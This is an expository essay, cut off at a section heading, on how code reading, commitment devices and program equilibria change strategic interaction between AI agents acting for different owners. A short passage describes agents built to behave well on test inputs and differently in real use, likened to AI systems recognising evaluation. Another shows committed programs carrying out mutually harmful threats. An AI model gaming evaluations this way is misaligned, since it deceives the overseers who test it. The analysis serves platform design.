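# Does giving AI systems more tools, such as reading each other's code, make strategic interaction easier or harder?

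## The question, and the game theory needed to answer it

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Most of it was developed for human players, who cannot read each other's minds and often cannot bind themselves to a promise. AI agents, however, can read each other's code before acting, or run copies of each other to see what they do, and a programmer can build an agent that keeps its promises even when breaking them would benefit it. These abilities make good outcomes stable that were not achievable before. They also give the players more outcomes to disagree about, so it is not obvious that they improve interactions between agents.

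AI agents already act for different owners. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell the belongings of 69 employees. The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without a human approving any of them. Owners represented by the stronger of two models did better. When selling the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average, in a market where the median price was $12. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service that lets agents complete transactions with each other, according to *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) from the payments news site PYMNTS.

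Suppose two such agents are about to deal with each other, each for its own owner, and the platform's designer can let each read the other's code before either acts. Until recently, whether to allow this was a question for theorists, who analysed small handwritten programs. The experiments in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write the programs and work out what an opponent's program would do, so the question is now a practical one for designers.

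### Why an extra ability can do harm

A lone decision-maker can ignore an option it doesn't want, so apart from the effort of choosing, more options never hurt. Osborne (2017), in *ECO316*, a set of lecture slides on applied game theory, gives an example of how this can fail when there is a second player. A challenger decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent already serves. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can acquiesce, which leaves the challenger with 2 and the incumbent with 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0. The incumbent does better by acquiescing, so the challenger expects no fight and enters. If the incumbent could not acquiesce, the challenger would expect a fight and stay out, and the incumbent would get 2 instead of 1.

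*How often does taking away options help*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simulation to estimate how common this is. The simulation generated random payoff tables, deleted one of a player's options and compared payoffs before and after, averaged over each game's stable outcomes. The deletion usually helped the player who lost the option less than a third of the time, and it helped the other player about half the time. The exact fractions don't mean much, because real interactions are not random tables and the averaging treats every stable outcome as equally likely. Still, the incumbent's predicament seems to be a minority case but not an extremely rare one.

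Reading code also gives a player information, and information can backfire in the same way. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) starts from David Blackwell's classic result that making an observation noisier never helps a lone decision-maker. It then considers two manufacturers who choose how much to produce. With the numbers in Osborne's slides, each unit sold earns 60 minus the total output of both firms. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 20 units and earns 400. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing, the first makes 30, because it knows that the second firm's best reply is then 15. The first firm earns 450, and the second earns only 225 despite knowing more. The second firm would do better if it could commit to producing 20 whatever it saw, but the first firm wouldn't believe it, since 15 is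 the best reply to 30.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected to this kind of comparison because it compares the equilibria of two different games. If both situations are placed inside one larger game of incomplete information, a player who alone learns more cannot end up worse off. That is a fair point about the value of information itself, but it should give a platform designer little reassurance, because announcing that agents can read each other's code changes what every agent knows about the others. The first manufacturer, for instance, made 30 units because it knew that the second would be watching.

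### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number, not necessarily an amount of money, that is higher the more the player likes the result. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The payoffs below, with the row player's first, are from Conitzer and Oesterheld's *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023).

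| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate the game with a story that suits AI agents better than the usual one about prisoners. Two charitable funds, each run by an AI system, have $10,000 each to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both give to the climate, each fund gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. These numbers differ from those in the table, but they come in the same order, and that order creates the dilemma.

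Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could move from 3 to 4 by defecting.

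An outcome is *efficient* if no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is inefficient because both players would prefer the 3, 3 they get from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation is efficient. The outcome where one player defects and gets 4 while the other cooperates and gets 0 is also efficient, since any change would leave the defector with less, so an efficient outcome need not be fair.

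A player's *minmax payoff* is the worst the others can threaten them with, meaning the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. Here it is 1, because the harshest thing the other player can do is defect, and the best reply to that earns 1. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. The outcomes 3, 3 and 1, 1 qualify, but 4, 0 does not. This cutoff matters because it is also used in the folk theorems, a family of results about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium.

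Players can end up badly off even when their interests conflict only slightly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, which Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe, two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each picks a quality from 0 to 7 and earns the lower of the two numbers. The agent that picked the lower number also earns a bonus of 4, which they split if they tie. If both pick 7, each gets 9. But an agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then does best by dropping to 5, and this undercutting continues until both pick 0. That is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets just 2 there, although both care mostly about quality.

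### Stag Hunt and Chicken

The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, but many games have several. The problem of which one the players will play, or should play, is called *equilibrium selection*. If each player acts for a different equilibrium, the result is *miscoordination*, and the outcome may not be an equilibrium. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two standard games.

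In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt stag, each gets 1. A hare hunter gets 0 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets −1.2. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both players prefer the first. But hunting stag is a hunter's better choice only if they think the chance that the other will hunt stag is above 6/11, or about 55%. Talking helps, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects the other to believe it does best by hunting stag.

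In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, exactly one driver swerves, and each driver wants it to be the other. Talk helps much less here, because both drivers will announce that they are going straight and both gain by pretending not to hear. In the third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to decide whether to swerve. This treats them equally, but they crash a quarter of the time and average 0.75 each, while taking turns swerving would average 1.

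### The tools

The *base game* is the interaction as it stands before anyone adds anything to it. A *tool* is an added ability to bind oneself, to inspect the other player, or to have an agreement enforced. These are the main ones:

- Unconditional commitment: a player fixes its own action in advance, either by removing the alternatives or by attaching a penalty to them. A driver in Chicken who visibly throws out the steering wheel has done the former.
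- Conditional commitment: a player binds itself to an action that depends on what others do or promise. The economics paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a shop that advertises televisions at $500 and promises to match any competitor's price.
- Code reading: each owner submits a program that receives the other owner's program as input and then acts. This is a *program game*, and theorists call a Nash equilibrium of it a *program equilibrium*.
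- Simulation: a program runs the other program, instead of analysing its text, and acts on the result.
- Mediator: a third party publishes a plan for how it will act, and players may hand it their choice of action.
- Contract: the parties sign an agreement that someone enforces. It either fixes their actions or sets payments between them, which leaves the actions free but changes what they are worth.
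- Repetition with a visible record: the players meet again and can see what each did before.

People have always been able to interact repeatedly, and Conitzer and Oesterheld call this many game theorists' usual explanation for human cooperation. Suppose that two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, that both cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, and that each values a payoff in the next round at a fraction *g* of the same payoff now. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *g*), and defecting at once is worth 4 + *g*/(1 − *g*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *g* is one third or more, so even fairly impatient players can sustain cooperation. But some games happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

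In a game played only once, the difference between unconditional and conditional commitments is large. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who unconditionally promises to cooperate lets the other player get 4 by defecting. If the player instead commits to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so does better by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues add that conditional commitments are much harder for one party to construct alone, probably because they require binding oneself to a more complicated pattern of behaviour, and that most of those in society may need several parties' consent. One exception is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, under which each participating US state commits to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national vote if enough other states do the same.

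Code reading gives software an easy way to do this. The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both owners submit it, both get 3, and an owner who switches to any other program gets at most 1. A mediator can support the same outcome, but then someone other than the players writes the rule. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes the mediator as committing to a rule for acting, which the players opt into.

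### What "easier" means

Bertschinger and colleagues explain that comparing the players' payoffs before and after a tool arrives does not work in general, because when a game has several equilibria, the result depends on which one the analyst picks for each case. "Easier" therefore has to cover four measures: the best equilibrium available, the worst one, the chance that the players settle on the same one, and the loss when they do not. The table gives these measures for the three base games and for the Prisoner's Dilemma with code reading, with equilibria ranked by the players' total payoff.

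| Game | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Settling on the same one | Result if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | No choice to make | Does not arise |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with code reading | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | Uncertain | 1, 1 if both programs cooperate only with exact copies |
| Stag Hunt | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | Depends on each hunter's confidence in the other | −1.2 for one, 0 for the other |
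| Chicken | 1.5 for one, 0.5 for the other | 0.75, 0.75 on average | Each driver has a different favourite | 0, 0 if both go straight |

Code reading triples the best equilibrium payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leaves the worst unchanged, but it also creates a coordination problem. The game now has equilibria with payoffs of (3, 3) and (1, 1), which makes it resemble a Stag Hunt, and it has others too. For example, one program might cooperate half the time if the other always cooperates, and defect otherwise. If the other program does always cooperate, the first owner gets 3.5 and the second gets 1.5. This is still better for the second owner than the 1 from mutual defection, so the outcome is an equilibrium if both owners submit programs that fit it. If each owner instead submits the program meant to earn 3.5, both programs defect, in a conflict much like Chicken. Conitzer and Oesterheld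 warn that each player may choose an equilibrium slightly better for itself, and that the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome. The existence of a good equilibrium also doesn't mean that agents will reach it. In the experiments they cite, standard learning algorithms learned mutual defection in both repeated games and program games, although cooperative equilibria existed.

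In this example, if the programs don't match, the players miss out on the gain they hoped for but still get 1 each, the same payoff as without the tool. A mismatch can be worse in Chicken. If both programs respond to an unexpected opponent by driving straight on, both owners get 0, which is less than the 0.5 that either could have guaranteed by swerving.

All four measures cover only the players, and what is easier for them may be worse for everyone else. For example, when every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop gains by undercutting the others, and shoppers can end up paying the monopoly price.

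## Work out which outcomes the tool makes possible

Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because neither player is making a best reply. So one way to work out what a tool adds is to count the players who can play something other than a best reply when they have it. With unconditional commitment, usually only one of the two players can, and mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires both. With conditional commitment, both can, and the only remaining limit is that each player must get at least their minmax payoff.

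### Unconditional commitment

In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) analysed two-stage games. In the first stage, all players simultaneously choose which of their own actions to rule out, if any, but each must keep at least one. In the second, they play with the actions they kept.

Two players can't reach mutual cooperation this way. Any player who can still defect in the second stage will do so, because defecting always gives a higher payoff. Both would have to rule it out in the first stage. But a player who expects the other to rule out defecting gets 4 by keeping the option and only 3 by giving it up. So each player keeps it, and both defect. Taking turns doesn't help, because once the first player has given up the option, the second still does better by keeping it.

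The obstacle is that both players face a temptation. In a game from Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, only the row player does:

| | Other plays a | Other plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Play a | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Play b | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitment, the row player chooses b because it is always better for it. The other player replies with b, and each gets 1. If the row player rules out b, the other player does best by playing a, and both get 2. Like the incumbent in the market-entry example, the row player gains by giving up an option, but here the other player gains too.

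Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, proved a more general result for two players who each choose a number, such as an output or a tax rate, and whose payoffs have a single peak in their own number. Each player may first rule out everything outside some interval. In any equilibrium outcome, at least one player is making a best reply in the base game. If neither were, each player's number would lie at the edge of the interval that player kept, with the best reply beyond it. Either player could then have done better by committing to a number slightly closer to its best reply, because the other would have stayed at its own edge. The original restrictions would therefore not have been an equilibrium.

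The two manufacturers in Osborne's slides earn 400 each when both produce 20 units, and would earn 450 each if both produced 15. But the best reply to 15 is 22.5, so each would gain by producing more, and no pair of restrictions can produce that outcome. One of them can instead commit to 30, which gives the same unequal result as moving first. According to Bade and colleagues, players in this class of games can always reach the equilibria of the base game and such leader-follower outcomes, but almost never an efficient one, and extra rounds of commitment do not change this.

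That last result depends on the class of games. Extra rounds of commitment can matter when players choose from a short list of actions. Ishii constructs a game with five actions per player whose only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. With four rounds of commitment, the players can reach payoffs of 9 and 10, even though both would gain by deviating from that outcome if they still could. They get there by giving up options in turn, with each step making the next one safe.

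Old equilibria can also disappear. In *Coordinating by Not Committing*, Dutta and Ishii (2013) subtracted a small penalty from a player's payoff for each commitment, allowed any number of rounds, and let players renounce the ability to commit. In Stag Hunt, as long as the payoffs contain no ties, the only remaining outcome is that both hunt stag, and the players can get there without committing to anything. A hunter who expected both to hunt hare would do better to take the penalty and commit to stag, since the other would follow. So a hunter who hasn't committed must expect both to hunt stag. This tool is rare in leaving fewer and better outcomes than before, but it relies on the penalty being small but not zero.

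### Promises that depend on the other side

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's promise has to depend on the other's. Promises of this kind can fit more than one outcome, or none. Suppose each player promises either to match the other's action or to mismatch it. If both promise to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one promises to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome fits, because the first promise requires equal actions and the second requires different ones. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives this example and a commercial one, in which two shops each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. The shops can't both keep their promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

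Nigel Howard had run into the problem in *Paradoxes of Rationality* (1971), his book on what he called metagames. He solved it by arranging the promises in levels. At the bottom level, a player picks an action. One level up, a player picks a rule for responding to the other player's action, and above that, a rule for responding to the other player's rule. Each rule refers only to the level below it, so the promises aren't circular.

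In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two levels of rules are enough for cooperation. The first player has four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match and mismatch. The second player decides how to respond to each one. Suppose the first picks "match", and the second cooperates against "match" and defects against the other three. Both cooperate and get 3. If the first switches to another rule, the second defects and the first gets at most 1. If the second switches to defecting against "match", the first defects too and both get 1. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium. But the number of options grows quickly with each level. The second player has 16 ways of responding to the four rules, and a third level would have 65,536. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this complexity is why the model found few applications.

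Another solution is to decide in advance what happens when promises clash. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) makes promises depend directly on actions and gives everyone the worst payoff in the game if the promises fit no outcome, or fit several of which none is best for all. With two players, any combination of actions that gives each at least what it can guarantee itself is an equilibrium. With four or more, every combination of actions is an equilibrium, even one where a player gets less than it could secure alone, because the players can arrange their promises so that any single deviation produces a clash. These results depend heavily on the assumed penalty, which somebody would have to impose unless the base game already contains it.

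### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program equilibrium*, made promises depend on the text of the other promise instead of on the action it leads to. This is possible with software because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare. The copy-checking program described earlier, which cooperates only with an identical text, does just that. Two copies cooperate without any circularity, because neither has to work out what the other will do. (The equilibrium is "very brittle", as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, put it, since one extra space in one of the texts makes both programs defect.)

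The recipe works in any two-player game. The owners pick a target, which may involve randomising, and both submit a program that plays the target against a copy of itself. Against any other program, it plays a strategy that holds the other player to their minmax payoff. An owner who submits a different program therefore gets at most that payoff, so submitting the agreed program is a best reply whenever the target gives at least as much. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria of this kind reach exactly the individually rational payoffs that the players can produce by randomising independently.

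The word "independently" costs the players a lot in some games. One is the fight-or-relinquish game from Kalai and colleagues:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player always does better by fighting, which guarantees it at least 2. But if a coin toss decided who relinquishes, each would average 5. Programs that randomise separately cannot achieve this. If each fights with probability *p*, each owner expects 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 3.125 at *p* = 5/8. At that probability, both programs fight 39% of the time, and both relinquish 14% of the time, leaving their owners with nothing.

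### The commitment folk theorem

A shared coin toss doesn't solve this by itself. In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a trusted source privately recommends an action to each player, and each player must want to follow the recommendation. In fight-or-relinquish, a player told to relinquish will fight anyway, so the only correlated equilibrium gives each player 2. The players also need something that binds them to the result of the toss.

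Kalai and colleagues provide both, using commitment devices. In their definition, a device specifies the action its owner will take against each device the other player might choose. It responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces. An advertisement promising to match any competitor's price qualifies if it refers to the price printed in the competitor's advertisement, but not if it refers to the price the competitor ends up charging. A lawyer can also be a device. Suppose two divorcing spouses can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If the payoffs are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and it is an equilibrium for both spouses to do so.

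Using a device is also voluntary. A player can always choose an action of the base game without committing, and the other player's device then cannot base its response on which action that player chose.

To prove their theorem, Kalai and colleagues construct one set of devices for each game. Each player submits three things: a proposed lottery over the outcomes of the base game, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The devices then work as follows:

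1. If the two proposed lotteries are identical, add the two numbers, drop anything before the decimal point, and use the remainder to draw an outcome from the lottery. Each player plays its part of that outcome.
2. If the proposals differ, or if either player has declined to commit, each plays its own fallback action.

In fight-or-relinquish, both players could propose an even chance of "first fights, second relinquishes" and the reverse, with fighting as the fallback. Suppose the first player fights if the remainder is below 0.5. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so the first player gets 10 and the second gets 0. The second player would now much rather fight, but its device has already committed it to relinquishing.

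Neither player can gain by changing what it submits. As long as the other player picks its number at random, the remainder is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so neither player can change the odds alone. Game theorists call this a *jointly controlled lottery*. A player who proposes a different lottery triggers the other player's fallback, which is chosen to limit the deviating player to its minmax payoff. In this example, the deviating player gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

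The theorem that follows covers every two-player game with finitely many actions. Any mixture of outcomes that gives both players at least their minmax payoffs results from some equilibrium. The folk theorem for repeated games gives the same set of payoffs, but here the players meet only once. The construction also extends to more than two players, as long as those who punish a deviator can coordinate.

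With the theorem, we can work out what a tool can add in a short calculation. We take all mixtures of the payoffs in the base game, discard those that leave any player below their minmax payoff, and compare the rest with the base game's equilibrium payoffs. The table shows the results for four games.

| Game | Minmax payoff | Best equal payoff without the tool | Best equal payoff with it | Most that one player can get with it |
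|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Fight-or-relinquish | 2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gains are large in the first two games, where both players face a temptation. In Chicken the tool adds less than it seems to, because a public coin toss to decide who swerves would already give each driver an average of 1, and both would want to obey it. In Stag Hunt the best outcome is already an equilibrium without the tool, so a designer whose agents face something like it can justify conditional commitment only if it helps them settle on that outcome.

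A variant that Kalai and colleagues call a game with fighting options shows that the devices must not reveal everything. In this game, players can fight in either of two styles. If both fight, one player (a trend setter) gets 3 when the styles differ and 1 when they match, while the other (a copier) gets 3 when they match and 1 when they differ. The payoffs from relinquishing are the same as before. To hold the opponent to an average of 2, a player must choose a style by tossing a coin and keep the result secret. If the opponent's device could read the style, it would choose its own style to earn 3. Kalai and colleagues therefore design their devices so that none can respond to another's fallback action. Tennenholtz's programs don't need this precaution, because they can toss the coin after they have read each other.

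In this game too, Tennenholtz's equilibria give the players at most about 3.1 each, while the devices allow 5, even though devices are if anything simpler than programs, since they don't randomise. The difference arises because Tennenholtz considered owners who each submit one definite program, whereas Kalai and colleagues let the owners randomise over what they submit, which makes the joint lottery possible. A platform that offers code reading could therefore close the gap by adding a random draw that neither side controls.

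The draw doesn't need a trusted third party. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, two players must decide who gets an indivisible item. Each puts the number 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and a contract awards the item to one player if the numbers match and to the other if they don't. A player who picks at random has an even chance of getting the item, whatever the other does. Software agents can replace the envelope with a large integer that is the product of either two or three primes. If factoring it is hard enough, nobody else can tell how many primes were used until its owner reveals them.

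Kalai and colleagues present their devices as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real applications. They also note that players need a high degree of coordination when there are so many equilibria. Their theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs in the table.

### Private information

Agents acting for different owners usually know things the other side doesn't, such as the highest price their owner would pay. Sometimes the choice of a device can convey this information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they cannot talk, they can meet at the right place at most two times out of three. They can do better if each chooses between two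 devices. The stubborn device always sends its player home. The flexible device sends its player to the other's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet in the right place.

In that example the players want the same thing. When they don't, each may want to misrepresent what it knows. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to games with private information, but only for payoffs that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player can gain by acting as if its private information were different. This condition can rule out every efficient outcome. For example, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them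 cannot, in general, be sure of trading whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

Letting players prove what they know solves this problem in many settings, because a player who stays silent looks as if it has something to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example where it fails. One country offers another a division of some territory, and they go to war if the second country refuses. Only the second country knows whether its army is weak or strong. It could let inspectors in to check, but they would also learn which of two places is vulnerable, and the first country could then make a profitable sneak attack. Without an inspection, the first country wouldn't risk the attack, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. So a strong country keeps the inspectors out. If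 the first country thinks strength is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that only a weak country would accept. When the second country is in fact strong, it refuses, and they fight a war that both could have avoided.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional as well. The second country's device admits inspectors only if the first country's device commits to an acceptable division and to no sneak attack. In the general construction, all players choose devices from an agreed profile. Each device reveals its owner's information to every player whose device belongs to the profile, and plays the agreed action if all the players' devices belong to it. If one player deviates, the others share their information with each other but not with the deviator, whom they punish.

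With such devices, the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*, meaning that each player, knowing only its own private information, expects at least as much as it would get under the harshest punishment. Every efficient outcome that meets this condition can therefore be reached in equilibrium. Incentive compatibility is no longer required, because the others act on what a player has proved about itself rather than what it claims.

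The conditions are demanding:

- Disclosure must be verifiable. A player may stay silent but cannot present false information as true.
- A device must be able to decide whether to disclose, and to whom, on the basis of the other devices, before it has given anything away.
- All players must be able to observe a random signal that they trust, so that they can coordinate their actions, including punishments.

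The second condition conflicts with the simplest form of code reading. If an agent's code or memory contains its owner's reservation price, then sharing the code to prove a commitment also reveals the price. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest splitting an agent into modules so that it can reveal its strategy but not its private data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box, which reports only what their devices agreed to disclose and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything more. A platform where agents read each other's full source therefore doesn't implement the tool in the theorem.

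### When reading code adds nothing

Reading can also reveal too little. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model every degree of transparency from full to none in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their framework, a program receives a belief about which program the other side submitted, rather than that program's text, and the designer controls how much the belief reveals. At one extreme, the belief identifies the program exactly, and at the other it is the same whatever the other side submits.

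Whether the tool makes new outcomes possible depends on what a player can change in its program without the opponent noticing. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program it might submit, every input that program might receive, and every action, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on that input. If both players have undetectable deviations, the program equilibria in which neither player randomises produce exactly the outcomes of the base game's pure-strategy equilibria.

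To prove this, suppose a program equilibrium leads to an outcome where one player isn't making a best reply. That player could switch to a program that makes the best reply but looks the same to the opponent's program. The opponent's program would receive the same input and act the same way, so the player would do better by switching, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. Conversely, programs that ignore their input and play a base-game equilibrium always form a program equilibrium, however much the programs can see. This is why mutual defection remains an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma even when programs can read each other's code.

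Suppose agents can see only which company built the other agent. If each company offers both an agent that would cooperate and one that would defect, an owner can switch between them and the other agent can't tell, so agents can't sustain cooperation based on the company alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can switch this way. That player will always defect in equilibrium, and the other, expecting this, will defect too.

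Testing an agent before dealing with it has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues consider an opponent that observes only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs. The program's owner can submit one that behaves well on all of them and differently in the real interaction. Tests deter this only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to AI systems recognising when someone is evaluating them.

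Undetectable deviations require a different lookalike for each action, so in a game with two actions, every group of indistinguishable programs needs at least two members. An exact fingerprint of each program rules out undetectable deviations because it leaves only one program in each group. The tool may still add nothing, since the theorem gives a sufficient condition for adding nothing, not a necessary one. But a designer can check whether an owner could change what its agent does in the real interaction without changing anything the other side sees.

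Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency can remove outcomes as well as add them. A program that sees more can detect deviations it would have missed, but the change in its input may also change its behaviour, so an arrangement that worked with less information may stop working. The game with fighting options shows how this could happen, because the punishment there works only while the opponent cannot read which style the punisher has picked. This does not prove that outcomes disappear, since Kalai and colleagues mention other ways to protect the punishment, such as a device that punishes any device that tries to read it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments of Duclaux and colleagues, more transparency did increase the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain, but the punishment in that game is simply to defect, which works just as well when the opponent can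 predict it.

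## Look for bad outcomes that the tool also makes stable

Under the commitment folk theorem, any outcome that gives each player at least their minmax payoff can be stable, even if it is bad for both. So a designer should work out the worst outcome that a tool makes possible as well as the best.

### Bad equilibria that were already there

A new tool often leaves the old equilibria in place. In the example from Kalai and colleagues, each of the divorcing spouses can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Each can also go without a lawyer and simply cooperate or defect. The table below uses the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the equilibria in bold.

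| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | Cooperate alone | Defect alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible lawyer | **3, 3** | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Tough lawyer | 1, 1 | **1, 1** | 4, 0 | **1, 1** |
| Cooperate alone | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect alone | 1, 1 | **1, 1** | 4, 0 | **1, 1** |

Allowing lawyers raises the number of equilibria from one to five. In one of the five, both spouses hire flexible lawyers and get 3 each. In the other four, they get 1 each.

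Hiring a flexible lawyer is *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so the larger number of equilibria doesn't make this game harder to play. A spouse who sees even a slight chance that the other will hire a flexible lawyer does strictly better by hiring one too. The four bad equilibria therefore hold only if each spouse is certain that the other won't hire one.

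This relies on the menu being short. Suppose there are two firms of flexible lawyers, each of whom cooperates only with colleagues from the same firm. Then neither firm is a safe choice, since spouses who pick different firms get 1 each. A platform that accepts any program has the same problem. Whatever program an owner submits, the other owner could have written one that defects against it and cooperates with some different program, so no program is weakly dominant. So for a designer, the number of equilibria matters less than whether each player has a safe choice that leads to a good equilibrium.

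### Outcomes worse than any in the base game

A tool can also stabilise outcomes that are worse than every equilibrium of the base game. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have a third action, H (for harm). A player who uses H gets −1 whatever the other does, and a player who doesn't use H gets 0 if the other does. H could represent jamming a channel that both agents need.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other plays H |
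|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, −1 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 |
| Play H | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

No player would choose H in the base game, because the other two actions always give a higher payoff. Without H, the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual defection is still the only Nash equilibrium and gives each player 1.

Now suppose each owner submits a program that can read the other's, and both choose one that defects with probability 0.8 and plays H with probability 0.2 against a copy of itself, but always plays H against anything else. Both programs defect 64% of the time, which gives each owner 0.64. Each program also plays H 20% of the time, which lowers its owner's payoff by 0.2, leaving 0.44. An owner who switches to any other program faces H for certain and gets at most 0. So neither owner gains by switching, even though both get less than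 half of what they would get without the tool. The outcome could be even worse, because the probability of H can rise to about 38% before an owner would do better by switching and taking the punishment.

This can't happen in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. The minmax payoff there is 1, the same as the payoff of the only equilibrium, so no worse outcome can be stable. Adding H lowers the minmax payoff to 0 without changing the equilibrium of the base game.

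In Chicken, commitment devices can make worse outcomes stable even without an extra action. The drivers' payoffs add up to 2 unless they crash, and 0 if they do, so two drivers who fare equally well average 1 minus the chance of a crash. If each driver's device drives straight against anyone who deviates, a deviator gets at most 0.5. The devices can therefore sustain a crash rate of up to one half, twice that of the coin-tossing equilibrium.

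Two owners who both prefer mutual cooperation seem unlikely to choose such programs, because each would have to expect the other to submit exactly the same strange program. A lopsided version is more worrying because one owner profits from it. Suppose the first owner's program defects against a program that cooperates with it 95% of the time, and plays H against any other. The second owner gets only 0.05 on average by submitting the program that usually cooperates, but at most 0 by submitting anything else. The first owner gets 3.85, which is above the limit of 3.67 in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma.

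An owner choosing actions by hand would hesitate to carry out this threat, because playing H lowers the owner's own payoff by 1. A program that its owner can no longer change will carry it out anyway. So once agents can bind themselves, a designer has to consider actions that hurt both sides, even if nobody would use them in the base game.

### Promises to pay

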